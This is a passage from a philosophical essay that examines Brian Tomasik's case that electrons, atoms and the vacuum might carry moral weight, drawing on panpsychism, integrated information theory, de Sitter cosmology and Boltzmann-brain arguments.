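Zero is impossible here only because Tomasik measures fit by the inverse of distance, which is positive at every finite distance. A measure that fell gradually to zero at some finite distance would also have no sudden jump. Similarly, a man with a full head of hair isn't slightly bald, even though nobody can say which lost hair would make him bald. The lack of a sharp line therefore doesn't settle whether electrons have any value. Tomasik has no numerical estimate of an electron's moral weight, and according to the notes of the conversation, his weights might fall so steeply with complexity that he and Muehlhauser would agree in practice.

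### Whether an electron avoids anything

If an electron has a trace of mind, repulsion might be bad for it because it resembles nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli. Tomasik says that if nociception means "noticing and avoiding some stimulus", then electrons do it very crudely when they move away from one another.

Saying that two electrons "avoid" each other suggests more than the physics contains. An injured dog limps, licks the wound and later keeps away from the place where it was hurt. It may put up with the pain to reach food, and a painkiller can change its behaviour while the injury stays the same. We say that the dog is avoiding something bad, and not merely moving, because it does these things. Two electrons that repel each other learn nothing from the encounter and cannot weigh the repulsion against a competing goal.

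Tomasik recognises part of this difficulty. Protons attract electrons, and he isn't sure that attraction differs morally from repulsion. He suggests that any net force on a particle might instead show that it is dissatisfied with its current state. But whether there is a net force on an object depends on the physical theory. In Newton's physics, gravity exerts a net force on a falling stone, while the forces on a stone lying on the ground cancel out. In Einstein's, gravity is not a force, so no force acts on the falling stone, and the ground pushes the resting one upwards. On Tomasik's suggestion, a stone would therefore be dissatisfied while falling if we use Newton's theory, but while resting if we use Einstein's.

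Evolution explains why damage feels bad to animals. Those that found burns unpleasant were more likely to survive and reproduce. Electrons don't reproduce and have no injuries to avoid, and they follow the same laws whatever happens to them. They could still have feelings that serve no purpose, but without natural selection, we have no reason to expect moving away from something to feel unpleasant and moving closer to feel pleasant.

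In *Electrons don't think*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2019) argues more directly that electrons lack the hidden states an inner life would require. Collisions produce more particles of a given type when that type has more variants, so if electrons could be in different hidden states of mind, collisions would produce more of them than physicists observe. In the comments, the philosopher Philip Goff replied that panpsychists don't add hidden properties to the electron, because they regard its spin and charge as forms of consciousness.

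Someone who thinks experience depends on computation can't give that reply, because a computation needs states that change. In an online discussion, *Electrons don't think or suffer*, Tomasik pointed out that an electron's position and velocity change all the time. Another participant objected that these changes can come from the surroundings rather than the electron itself. Even so, an electron's spin can take two values, which is enough for the simplest two-state machine. Atoms have many more states, because their electrons can occupy different energy levels. Hossenfelder's argument is therefore good evidence that electrons lack a rich inner life, but much weaker evidence that atoms lack even a trace of one.

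### Vinding's reasons for doubt

Magnus Vinding's *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent* starts with people with rare genetic conditions who seem never to feel pain, or never to suffer. Their brains contain countless particles, chemical reactions and kinds of information processing, so none of these seems to be enough for suffering. The same is true of anyone during a comfortable moment. Vinding considers the objection that hidden parts of these brains are suffering, and replies that the processes these people are aware of also consist of particles and signals but involve no suffering.

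This is good evidence against the idea that every cell or particle suffers significantly, but it is little evidence about amounts as small as those in Tomasik's argument. At his break-even point of 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's sentience per atom, all the atoms in a human body would together have about 7 × 10⁻⁴³ of a person's sentience. Nobody would notice that amount, even if the atoms' feelings somehow became part of their own.

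Vinding next argues that suffering in animals depends on specific genes and neural structures. If generic physical processes could produce it, we should expect to find it in a much wider range of structures. He compares suffering with wanting to go to a Taylor Swift concert to share the event on Instagram. Nobody thinks we should be agnostic about whether electrons want this, because we know the wish requires complex abilities. Vinding grants that suffering is a much broader category, so what we know about its causes counts less strongly against electrons suffering. Tomasik could reply that electrons have an even fainter trace of this wish than of suffering, but few people would accept that. The argument leaves open whether matter has experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

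Vinding also doubts that suffering in fundamental physics deserves much priority, even if we can't rule it out. One could hold that no quantity of "micro-discomfort" is as bad as a single case of extreme suffering. The future might also contain astronomical numbers of beings in obvious torment, a risk he considers much less speculative. Campaigning for electrons could increase extreme suffering overall, by distracting people from it or making those who want to reduce it look absurd.

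### After the last minds

Tomasik argues that the conclusion holds even if an atom has far less than 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's sentience, because the comparison so far covers only the present. He generously assumes that intelligent computation will last 10²⁰⁰ years, the longest estimate he found for how long protons and neutrons will survive. After that, space will still contain about 10⁻⁹ joules of energy per cubic metre. In the usual popular picture, pairs of "virtual" particles keep appearing in it and vanishing.

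This could go on for ever, but Tomasik stops the clock at 10^(10^(10⁵⁶)) years, an estimate of the time until a random fluctuation starts a new big bang. The ratio between the two periods is

10^(10^(10⁵⁶)) / 10²⁰⁰ = 10^(10^(10⁵⁶) − 200).

Subtracting 200 makes practically no difference to the exponent. Unless the value of a year of empty space is unimaginably close to zero, the vacuum outweighs everything that intelligent beings ever experience. Tomasik adds that this is also a problem for people who think consciousness is all or nothing, since even a probability of 10^(−10^(10⁵⁵)) that virtual particles are conscious would be large enough for the vacuum to dominate.

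### Whether anything happens in empty space

The picture of particles that appear and vanish is misleading. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, separate three things that physicists call fluctuations:

- **Vacuum fluctuations** are a spread in the results that measurements could give. They exist even in a state that never changes, and virtual particles are a way of describing them.
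- **Measurement-induced fluctuations** occur when a device measures a system repeatedly and records different results.
- **Boltzmann fluctuations** occur when the microscopic state of a system keeps changing and occasionally arrives at an orderly arrangement.

Virtual particles are not events, so they should get no weight if experience depends on computation and computation requires one state to lead to another. The long-run argument depends on Boltzmann fluctuations, which would be real changes.

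Whether these will occur depends on the fate of the universe. If dark energy stays constant, the universe will approach de Sitter space, which is empty and expands at a steady rate. A horizon surrounds each observer, and nothing beyond it can reach them. A particle detector in de Sitter space would register faint heat, so many physicists have assumed that particles, and very rarely larger objects, must form there from time to time. Boddy and colleagues argue instead that the last disturbances disappear across the horizon and leave a state in which nothing changes. A detector would register heat only because it was out of equilibrium with its surroundings, and no such detectors will be left. For the same reason, the vacuum would not jump to a higher energy, which is one way a new universe might begin.

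Their proposal requires the mathematical space of possible quantum states to have infinitely many dimensions, because a system with finitely many eventually returns close to its earlier states and fluctuates on the way. It also assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If quantum states sometimes collapse at random, as some rival theories hold, they would expect real fluctuations.

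Physicists have not settled the matter. *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (Banks and Fischler, 2026) reports that most physicists think a de Sitter universe has finite entropy, which many take to mean a finite number of dimensions. The cosmologist Sean Carroll, who co-wrote the 2014 proposal, now explores the finite case too. In *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani, 2026), the energy levels have specially chosen values that make the universe repeat itself exactly. Each cycle ends in a big crunch long before an ordinary universe of that size would return to its starting point, so relatively few fluctuations have time to occur.

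A and colleagues avoid the return to earlier states in a different way, by arguing that the rule governing how a de Sitter universe changes could itself vary over time. In their model, our universe lies inside a black hole in a larger universe and merges with it long before any recurrence, though nobody inside could find this out in advance. In *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, Nomura and Ugajin (2026) treat the absence of observers formed by fluctuations in empty space as an assumption that a correct theory of quantum gravity would have to justify.

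If fluctuations do occur, small ones are overwhelmingly more common than large ones. *More About the Spontaneous Breaking of Time Reversal in de Sitter Space* (2026) gives the probability of finding an object of mass M as roughly exp(−M/T), where T is the temperature of the space in the same units. For our universe, T will be about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, which makes the probability roughly 10^(−10³⁹) for an object with the mass of an electron and 10^(−10⁶⁹) for one with the mass of a brain. The only common fluctuations would be about as energetic as T itself, such as photons with wavelengths at least as long as the distance to the horizon. Simple physical systems would therefore outnumber minds by far more than they do today, but most of them would be even less like an animal in pain than two electrons are.

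### Boltzmann brains

Fluctuations in empty space could also produce Boltzmann brains with false memories. *Dreaming the dream* (Freiberger, 2014) quotes Carroll's explanation that, given enough time, fluctuations could produce a virus, a rabbit or a working human being. Tomasik uses an estimate of 10^(10⁵⁰) years for the first such brain. The formula based on mass suggests a much longer time, but both are negligible beside the 10^(10^(10⁵⁶)) years before the next big bang. An enormous number of these brains would therefore form before then, and the vacuum would matter most even to someone who cares only about human minds.

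Many physicists treat this as a sign that something is wrong with the cosmology. As Boddy and colleagues explain, most observers with your present thoughts would be brains that had just formed by chance. You could not then trust your memories, including those of the observations that support the cosmology. A theory that predicts mostly Boltzmann brains therefore undermines its own evidence.

Tomasik at first drew the same conclusion. He changed his mind in 2015 after adopting anthropic decision theory, in which agents consider the effects of their choice across all their copies without first working out which copy they are. We may be able to use this theory to decide how to act if Boltzmann brains exist, but it doesn't restore our reasons for believing the cosmology that predicts them.

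The Boltzmann-brain problem also does not rule out small fluctuations, since a universe could contain them throughout its existence and still avoid the problem by decaying before the first brain forms. Tomasik notes that even without any fluctuations, ordinary matter will probably outlast intelligent life by an astronomical margin, though he admits that the case for physics is then "less of a slam dunk".

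### Particles, fields and simulations

Tomasik reaches his figure of 10⁸⁰ by treating each atom as something that might feel. But he also cites Carroll's view that the universe consists of fields, and that particles are excitations in them, like waves in an ocean. If each of the 25 known kinds of elementary particle corresponds to one field that fills all of space, and each field is one individual, there are about 25 individuals. If we instead count every region as wide as the Planck length, which may be the smallest meaningful distance, the observable universe contains about 10¹⁸⁵ of them. The choice of unit changes the count by more than 180 orders of magnitude, and we cannot tell from physics which unit could be a subject of experience.

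Even the presence of particles can depend on how the observer is moving. An accelerating detector registers heat in empty space where a detector at rest registers none. Nomura and Ugajin suggest that this heat need not mean "physical" particles are there, only that other systems respond as if in a heat bath. On that view, counting the particles a detector would register could mean counting things that don't exist without the detector.

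Tomasik also responds to his own suggestion that we may live in a simulation with little detailed physics. The computer running the simulation must exist in a universe with its own physics, which our choices might influence. Living in a simulation would also make our descendants less likely to have the computing power to create vast numbers of digital minds, which weakens the case for worrying about those minds too. Tomasik isn't sure whether it changes their importance relative to physics.

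### What anyone could change

Tomasik tentatively suggests ways a very advanced civilisation could affect suffering in physics, such as changing the temperature of matter. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so it is about a hundred times lower at 3 degrees above absolute zero than at room temperature. Cooling a system could therefore allow more computation with the same energy, and perhaps more sentience. But if sentience depends directly on energy, its total may be impossible to change, because energy is conserved.

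A civilisation might also try to change which kinds of processes occur. Perhaps matter in the sun suffers more than matter in asteroids, or diffuse stars contain more suffering than dense ones. Tomasik admits that choosing between them seems almost absurd at present. Managing atoms one by one is probably impossible, because whatever managed an atom would itself consist of many atoms.

The largest effects would come from permanently altering empty space. If our vacuum doesn't have the lowest possible energy, it could decay into another with different constants of nature, destroying everything in its path. Tomasik doesn't recommend triggering such a decay, and he doesn't know whether the new vacuum would contain less suffering. He mentions it because it suggests that other ways of changing physics on a large scale may exist. But if Boddy and colleagues are right that the vacuum is quiescent,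 the empty space of the far future would contain little to improve.

Tomasik also doubts that persuading others to care about physics would reduce suffering. He gives more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and most people don't. He thinks a typical person would be about as likely to decide that physics contains more happiness than suffering as the reverse. People who found more happiness might want to create as much physics as possible, and so might people who value complexity or beauty. He suspects that creating physics is easier than getting rid of it. But people concerned about suffering could influence the debate by starting it, and there may be ways to reduce suffering in physics that everyone would welcome. He finds the balance unclear.

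## Panpsychism and pancomputationalism on the moral status of matter

Tomasik calls his view panpsychism, but most panpsychist philosophers don't think an electron has experience because of what it does, so their case doesn't depend on any likeness between repulsion and pain. Gottlieb and Fischer examine Russellian panpsychism, named after Bertrand Russell. It starts from the idea that physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is in itself. A physicist can say that two negative charges repel each other, but not what charge is apart from such effects. Russellian panpsychists propose that the underlying nature of at least some properties like charge is a simple form of experience.

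Panpsychists want to explain how brains come to have experience. Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, set out the usual argument for panpsychism. If no purely physical account of matter can explain experience, then experience must be a basic feature of the world, and it is simpler to suppose that all matter has this feature than that only brains do. They also describe an argument from continuity, which resembles Tomasik's rejection of sharp lines. A foetus develops so gradually that no moment seems the right one for experience to begin.

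Pancomputationalism has consequences for experience only when combined with functionalism. The table compares this combination with two other views on which very simple things can be conscious, Russellian panpsychism and integrated information theory.

| | Russellian panpsychism | Pancomputationalism with functionalism | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has experience? | Fundamental things such as electrons, as well as people and animals | Whatever implements a mind-like computation, even faintly | Any system that is more integrated than the systems it overlaps with |
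| In virtue of what? | Its inner nature, which physics leaves out | The computation it carries out | How strongly its parts affect one another as a whole |
| How many subjects does a rock contain? | At least one for each fundamental particle | Every possible mind on the unlimited form, and at most a few simple ones on the limited form | Perhaps one for each atom or molecule, with no overlaps |
| Are the experiences rich or simple? | Simple in particles | Rich and simple on the unlimited form, only simple on the limited form | Simple in small systems |
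| Does interpretation play a part? | No | Yes, unless a stricter definition of implementation removes it | No |

On Tomasik's view, a rock's agony can be rich but faintly implemented. A panpsychist doesn't need degrees of implementation, because an electron has whatever experience it has, though that experience may be very weak. Triviality arguments don't threaten panpsychism, since it doesn't rely on mappings. The two approaches can also be combined. According to *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* (Roelofs and Kuske 2024), many panpsychists hold that functional organisation goes together with the structure and content of particular experiences, even though it doesn't explain why experience exists at all.

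### Whether the rock itself is a subject

Panpsychists face the combination problem of explaining how small subjects combine into a large one. Their answers determine whether they think a rock has experience of its own, beyond that of its particles. Universalists think that every object and every collection of objects has some experience. Restrictive panpsychists attribute experience only to those that are unified in the right way, so they can deny that a rock is a subject, much as one can deny that a crowd of people with headaches itself has a headache.

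The restrictive view is closer to common sense, but its supporters have to explain what unifies a subject. Roelofs and Kuske describe a version on which only living organisms, including plants and bacteria, qualify as subjects. Itay Shani requires a subject to be a cohesive system that maintains its own organisation. Roelofs and Buchanan object that even a heap of sand has some cohesion, from friction and gravity, and that any exact threshold would look arbitrary. A sharp threshold would also weaken the argument from continuity, one of the attractions of panpsychism. Cosmopsychists treat the whole universe as the fundamental subject and explain its parts in terms of it. If the universe is the only subject, the number of subjects does not depend on the number of atoms.

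Panprotopsychism holds that particles are not conscious but have properties that together make up experience when the particles are arranged in the right way, as in a brain. A panprotopsychist can agree with panpsychists that physics leaves out the inner nature of matter and still deny that electrons have any welfare.

### Whether electrons can fare well or badly

Gottlieb and Fischer assume that anything with a welfare has moral standing, and they look for a theory on which conscious electrons would have a welfare. The phenomenal theory holds that the capacity for any experience is enough to have one. They test it with an imaginary subject, Grey, who can only ever see a still, uniform field of grey. It is hard to see how Grey's life could go well or badly. But some philosophers think that knowledge is good for whoever has it, and that merely having an experience is a kind of knowledge. If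 both claims are right, Grey has a little of one good thing, and an electron might too. Electrons would then have moral standing without any suffering, so this gives little support to an argument about pleasure and pain.

On the valenced-state theory, only beings that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences have a welfare. Gottlieb and Fischer argue that electrons would probably meet this condition too. If Jane breaks her leg, panpsychists want the facts about her pain to follow entirely from the experiences of her particles and how those particles fit together. Gottlieb and Fischer don't see how an unpleasant experience could follow from parts whose experiences were all neutral. Some philosophers do reduce unpleasantness to something else, such as a desire for a sensation to stop, but people usually become panpsychists because they find reductions of experience unconvincing.

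Roelofs and Kuske reply that valence might arise from a blend of experiences that are not themselves pleasant or unpleasant. Physicists know of only about 25 kinds of elementary particle, yet people experience a vast range of colours, smells, sounds and feelings. Panpsychists therefore have to accept that combining a few basic experiences can produce many new ones, such as the smell of coffee, and unpleasantness might be another.

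A premise that Gottlieb and Fischer use later creates a further difficulty. They cite the philosopher Pat Lewtas, who argues that particles have their experiences continuously, because properties such as an electron's mass never change. But Jane's brain is made of the same kinds of particle whether she is in pain or enjoying a meal. If their experiences stay the same, the difference between her pain and her pleasure must come from how the particles are arranged. A panpsychist could still say that some kinds of particle are always slightly uncomfortable and others always slightly content, and that the arrangement determines which feelings reach Jane. This would keep valence at the level of particles, but we would have no reason to think that electrons, rather than quarks, are the uncomfortable ones.

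An electron might move away from another to escape discomfort or because it enjoys the movement, and Roelofs and Kuske point out that nothing it does favours either explanation. If we already believe that electrons have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, this means only that we can't tell which they have. Otherwise, it is some evidence that they have neither, since an animal in pain behaves differently from one that is enjoying itself.

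### How much a single electron would matter

Moral standing does not determine how much a being counts. Gottlieb and Fischer illustrate two approaches with a choice between sparing 5 humans and sparing 2,500 pigs from ten minutes of pain. On a hierarchical view, the same loss of welfare counts for less in some beings than in others. If each individual would lose 5 units of welfare and a pig's status is a thousandth of a human's, the humans' loss counts as 25 and the pigs' as 12.5. On a unitarian view, equal losses always count equally, but each pig may have only 0.005 units to lose, in which case the totals are again 25 and 12.5.

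A hierarchical view needs a reason to rank electrons far below people. Gottlieb and Fischer consider one possible reason, that people are irreplaceable. A new child does not make up for the loss of another in the way that a new rosemary bush can replace a dead one. They doubt that this separates people from electrons. If consciousness makes someone irreplaceable, then conscious electrons are irreplaceable too. If self-consciousness is required, infants may be replaceable, unless all experience includes some self-consciousness, in which case conscious electrons have it too.

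They overlook a simpler basis for the distinction. A child has particular memories and relationships, while two electrons in the same state are exactly alike, and swapping them changes nothing. This is a good reason to think that electrons are replaceable, but a replaceable being can still suffer, so it doesn't settle how much their pain would matter.

The unitarian approach depends on how much welfare an electron can have. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that it may have more than any other kind of being, because it exists for the lifespan of the universe and its experience never stops. But a long life can only partly make up for weak feelings. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or roughly 170 million human lifetimes of 80 years. An electron that old would need about six billionths of a person's welfare at each moment to match one person's lifetime total. At 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's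 welfare, its total so far would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶² of a human lifetime's. If electrons last forever, any constant amount above zero will eventually add up to more than a human lifetime's welfare, but nobody has shown that electrons have any.

Lifespan also doesn't affect Tomasik's comparison, which is between all the atoms that exist at one time and all the people alive at that time. Replacing one long-lived electron with a succession of short-lived ones would leave the total unchanged. Following a single electron through billions of years may not even make sense, since electrons are indistinguishable and may be only excitations of one field.

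### What intuition can detect

Most people reject these views from the outset because it seems obvious that rocks and electrons feel nothing. Roelofs and Buchanan try to work out how much weight this reaction deserves. They find that people rank things in a fairly stable order: awake adults first, then mammals, birds and babies, then fish and flies, then trees and bacteria, and finally rocks and radiators. People disagree about where in this order consciousness stops, but few would say that plants have it and fish don't.

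Roelofs and Buchanan think panpsychists would give up too much if they dismissed the whole ranking as a prejudice, because the ability that makes a toaster seem to feel nothing also makes a crying friend with a bleeding leg seem to be in pain. If we stopped trusting that ability altogether, we would lose our ordinary grounds for believing that other people have feelings.

They propose instead that we can intuitively detect only experiences like our own. We infer that a creature is conscious by recognising its pain, fear or desire, so we would miss an entirely unfamiliar kind of experience. On this view, if something seems conscious, it probably is, but if it doesn't, we can conclude only that it lacks the kinds of experience we know.

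Pain is familiar, so if an electron were in pain, we should be able to recognise it with enough effort. Electrons seem to us to feel nothing, which is then evidence that they don't suffer, even if they are conscious. Philip Goff worries that if plants are sentient, vegans will have nothing left to eat. Roelofs and Buchanan answer that a vegan who has good evidence of suffering in animals and none in plants can become a panpsychist and keep the same diet.

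The argument works much better for plants than for electrons. We recognise pain through behaviour and physiology, but it can be present when much of this evidence is missing. François Kammerer, a philosopher who thinks that consciousness is an illusion, imagines a man who wakes every night in agony, completely paralysed, and forgets it by morning. Nobody watching him would notice anything, though a brain scan might show the pain. We have no idea what test could do the same for an electron, so failing to recognise pain in it is weak evidence that it feels none. The evidence is weaker still if the pain is as faint as Tomasik's break-even figure allows.

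Roelofs and Buchanan also consider whether destroying a conscious thing could be wrong even if it has no pleasures, pains or goals. A panpsychist can deny this, or accept it but hold that a plant's claim to survival matters less than an animal's need for food. They could also hold that nothing ever destroys consciousness. If the ashes of a dead animal are themselves conscious, death changes the form of consciousness without ending it. Death would then be bad only for familiar reasons, such as lost pleasure, frustrated wishes and the grief of others.

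### Subjects inside people

Cells, organs and brain regions lie between particles and people in scale, and some of them may also be subjects. Crummett (2022), in *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, defines a "non-agential subject" as one that exists within an organism and has morally significant experiences, but is not responsible for some or all of the organism's voluntary actions. He argues that typical adults may well contain such subjects. Gottlieb and Fischer report that panpsychism is one of several theories that would lead to this conclusion.

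Blackmon (2016) argues in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* that if a mind depends only on the intrinsic physical properties of something like a brain, a typical human brain hosts many minds at once. The argument doesn't need panpsychism. Some patients remain conscious after surgeons disconnect an entire hemisphere of their brain, so the remaining hemisphere can support a mind by itself. If only intrinsic properties matter, it could already have supported one before the operation. Someone who thinks a mind also depends on what surrounds the hemisphere can reject this inference.

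Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, illustrates the possibility with an imaginary letter from his own visual cortex, which signs itself Vincent. Vincent contains four to six billion neurons, far more than the 300 million Coleman gives for a cat. He never gets to decide anything, and he processes images whenever Coleman's eyes are open and often while Coleman sleeps. He isn't in much pain, but he complains that a mind as sophisticated as his deserves a life of its own and has instead become a slave. Coleman adds that other parts of the brain may be worse off, such as the circuits involved in pain or nausea.

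A panpsychist could reply that subjects exist only at the level of particles and of whole animals. Coleman calls this ad hoc, because any rule based on complexity that excluded Vincent would also exclude cats. That is true of rules based on complexity alone, but other rules are possible. Roelofs and Kuske suggest that we have more reason to attribute pleasure and displeasure to a system that weighs several drives against one another. A cat's brain does this, and a visual cortex presumably doesn't. Under such a rule, Vincent could still be conscious, but we would have reason to doubt that he could be frustrated by his situation. The letter seems persuasive partly because Coleman has given Vincent language, ambitions and a sense of injustice, and a person needs much more than a visual cortex to have these.

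Evidence for extra subjects is also thin. One researcher at Rethink Priorities, which studies how to compare the welfare of different species, puts the chance that a person with a split brain contains more than one subject at no more than 10%. The researcher gives at most a 2.5% chance that an octopus has one subject in its central brain and one in each arm, arguing that we shouldn't count extra subjects without evidence that the parts are conscious. Panpsychists think their general theory gives them reason to believe the parts are conscious, so they are unlikely to accept estimates this low.

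Extra subjects create a problem for anyone adding up welfare. If universalism is right, almost every collection of particles in Jane's body is a subject, and many of these collections include the parts of her brain that are in pain. Counting the pain of her broken leg once for each of them would produce an absurdly large total. Roelofs (2022), in *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds*, argues that many overlapping minds are no more problematic than many overlapping physical objects. As Coleman describes Roelofs's position, overlapping subjects can share a single pain, and we don't have the same reasons to relieve a shared pain as we would two separate ones.

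Coleman objects that two subjects must have two experiences of the pain, just as a tumour shared by conjoined twins is a problem for each of them. The comparison is convincing for twins, who have separate lives, but much less so for Jane and a second subject consisting of Jane minus one atom in her foot. Universalists need something like Roelofs's view, because otherwise total welfare would depend mostly on the number of ways to group particles. If we count experiences instead of subjects, adding overlapping subjects doesn't change the total.

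Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, argue that there may sometimes be no definite whole number of conscious subjects. This would be awkward for an ethical theory that gives each subject a fixed share of concern, though less so for one that adds up experiences.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, has a rule that prevents such overlaps. The theory measures how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Two switches that never interact have no integrated information, because we can describe each one without the other. If each switch controls what the other does next, describing them separately leaves out that influence, so the pair has a small positive amount. The measure depends on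 causes and effects within the system, so nobody has to interpret the system's states as symbols.

Most free-floating atoms and molecules also have a little integrated information, and so a little consciousness. But a system counts as a subject only if it is a local maximum, meaning that it has more integrated information than any system it overlaps with. Roelofs and Kuske give the example of a water molecule that is conscious in the air but stops being conscious once it becomes part of someone's brain. They report that the cells of a plant are probably more integrated than the whole plant, which would make the plant a society of subjects rather than a subject itself.

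The rule makes counting far easier. If subjects can't overlap, 10⁸⁰ atoms contain at most 10⁸⁰ subjects, not the 2^(10⁸⁰) we would get by counting every group of atoms. But it hardly reduces the total for simple matter. Ten billion human bodies contain about 7 × 10³⁷ atoms, so even if none of those atoms were conscious, the number of candidate subjects would fall by less than one part in 10⁴². Coleman also considers the rule ad hoc, since the rest of the theory ties experience to a quantity that comes in degrees, and a system doesn't lose its own complexity when it becomes part of something larger.

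Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in 2014. As Roelofs and Buchanan report it, the theory implies that certain grids of logic gates that are very easy to build would be more conscious than people. If each gate in a square grid affects its neighbours, cutting a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 gates into equal halves breaks at least 1,000 connections, and cutting a larger grid in half breaks more. Integration can therefore keep growing as the grid gets larger, even if the grid does nothing intelligent.

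Aaronson thinks this refutes the theory. He argues that we learn what "consciousness" means partly from clear cases, so a theory that gets them badly wrong is like a theory of heat on which boiling water is colder than ice. Tononi replied that strong intuitions have often misled people, such as the intuition that the Earth stands still. Roelofs and Buchanan answer for panpsychists that we can define consciousness from our own case, as having states like ours, without using rocks or grids as a contrast. This defends the claim that a grid has some experience, but it gives much less support to the claim that a grid has more experience than a person, because our own experience doesn't show that integration is the right measure of how much experience something has.

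If moral weight rose in proportion to integrated information, a large enough grid could matter more than all of humanity. But integrated information measures how conscious a system is, not whether its experience is pleasant. The grid could have a great deal of experience with nothing in it to enjoy or suffer from. Supporters of integrated information theory therefore need a separate theory of valence before they can derive total welfare, whether for grids or for atoms.

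### Whether a bad moral result counts against a theory

Morozov (2025), in *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism*, treats the moral consequences of panpsychism as evidence against it. He starts from sentientism, the view that all and only conscious beings have moral status, which explains why stepping on a squirrel is wrong in a way that stepping on an acorn isn't. But if everything is conscious, everything has moral status, and sentientism can no longer explain the difference. Morozov thinks there are good reasons for both views, so he considers four ways to reconcile them and finds a drawback in each.

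- **Only some experiences matter.** Panpsychists could limit moral status to beings with pleasant, unpleasant or motivating experiences. Morozov replies with a dilemma. If we can explain such experiences in other terms, panpsychism loses its advantage over ordinary physicalism. If we can't, they are either basic, in which case particles may have them, or they appear from nothing in complex systems, which is what panpsychists wanted to avoid.
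- **Particles are not conscious.** Panprotopsychists can say this, but they then have to explain how subjects arise from parts that aren't subjects.
- **Moral status depends on something else.** Perhaps a being must be able to evaluate its own experiences. Morozov imagines a slime that feels pain but cannot think, and a robot that functions like a person but feels nothing. He finds it plausible that torturing the slime would be wrong and that the robot has no claim on us.
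- **Ethics has to change.** Panpsychists could accept duties to all matter. Morozov calls this the Manichaean strategy, after an ancient religion whose followers thought that even walking on the ground hurt nature. Concern for the environment makes the idea seem less strange, but mostly because people and animals depend on the environment.

The first strategy is more defensible than Morozov allows. In his dilemma, he assumes that everything that isn't basic is either reducible to physics or inexplicable, so he overlooks the possibility that valence comes from combining simpler experiences. Panpsychists already need some account of such combinations to explain colours and smells.

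Morozov adds that we don't know what particles experience, so we should be careful with them in case they can suffer. But the mere possibility of suffering isn't enough to decide what we should do. Roelofs and Buchanan imagine a table that suffers agony until someone paints it red. Painting it would be a small burden compared with the agony, yet we don't paint tables as a precaution, because we could invent any number of similar stories in which a different action was needed.

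Even if all four strategies failed, their failure might not be evidence about consciousness. Most people who are sure that rocks don't matter believe this because they think rocks feel nothing. If they learned that a rock was in agony, they would probably change their minds about its moral status. Their moral judgement therefore depends on the belief that panpsychists dispute, and can't provide independent support for it. Someone who is certain of sentientism and gives panpsychism a one in five chance should give at least a one in five chance that electrons have moral status. They can't also be 99% sure that electrons don't matter and use this to rule out panpsychism.

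A moral judgement could count against a theory of mind if it had some other support, as it does in Coleman's argument, which is addressed to people who believe in a benevolent God. If panpsychism fills every brain with frustrated servants, such a God would have had a reason not to create a world like that, so belief in God is a reason to doubt panpsychism. Someone without that belief has no similar reason to expect consciousness to be distributed in a morally convenient way.

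Gottlieb and Fischer think that panpsychists can accept that electrons have moral status. They argue that this status probably makes no practical difference, because nobody can tell what would benefit an electron. They compare panpsychism with David Lewis's theory that all possible worlds are as real as ours, which would be much harder to accept if it implied that we may let children drown. The comparison shows why people resist a theory that would radically change how they live. But whether we can help electrons has no bearing on whether they feel anything. If the belief that electrons don't matter were good evidence against panpsychism, it would still be good evidence when we could do nothing for them.

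One could also keep panpsychism and give up sentientism. Roelofs and Kuske quote the philosopher Keith Frankish, who argues that a property found everywhere cannot be what makes people and animals matter. They doubt that many panpsychists will agree, since panpsychист arguments treat consciousness as a deep feature of reality. Frankish's argument also overlooks the possibility that consciousness is everywhere but matters only in certain amounts or forms. Mass is everywhere too, and a falling piano is still more dangerous than a falling feather because it has more mass.

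## Whether welfare in matter cancels out or cannot be changed

Even if ordinary matter contains an enormous amount of welfare, this may not give anyone a reason to act differently. A choice between two options depends only on how their outcomes differ. Suppose atoms contain ten billion times as much suffering as humanity does. If that amount will be the same whether or not we cure a disease, we can ignore it when deciding whether to cure the disease.

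There are four main arguments for leaving matter out of our decisions in this way:

- For every pain in a rock there is an equal pleasure.
- We cannot tell what is good or bad for a particle, so the expected effect of anything we do to it is zero.
- The total stays the same whatever we do.
- Every possible experience already exists somewhere, so nobody can add another.

Distance also limits what anyone can change. Tomasik's break-even figure of 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's sentience per atom is based on every atom in the observable universe, and nearly all of them are far beyond our reach. Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. At the break-even figure, they would together have 10⁻²⁰ of one person's sentience, so transforming them all would make far less difference than relieving one person's itch. For Earth's atoms to equal its people, each would need about 10⁻⁴⁰ of a person's sentience. Matter could therefore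 account for most of the total welfare without being the main consideration in any choice that people now face, though this would not apply to a civilisation able to reshape galaxies.

### Pleasures that mirror the pains

If any mapping counts, a rock that runs a painful program under one interpretation runs a pleasant program under another. Its total welfare is zero if every painful interpretation has a pleasant counterpart of equal weight.

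Relabelling a brain's pain as pleasure does not give an equally good interpretation that could cancel the pain out. Tomasik mentions a hypothesis that short bursts of dopamine signal that things went better than expected, and short bursts of serotonin that they went worse. He points out on Reducing Suffering that the two chemicals could just as easily have had each other's roles. But once the rest of the brain responds to dopamine by repeating whatever came before it, reading dopamine as bad news implies that the animal keeps seeking what it dislikes. That reading needs a more complicated explanation, so it gets less weight.

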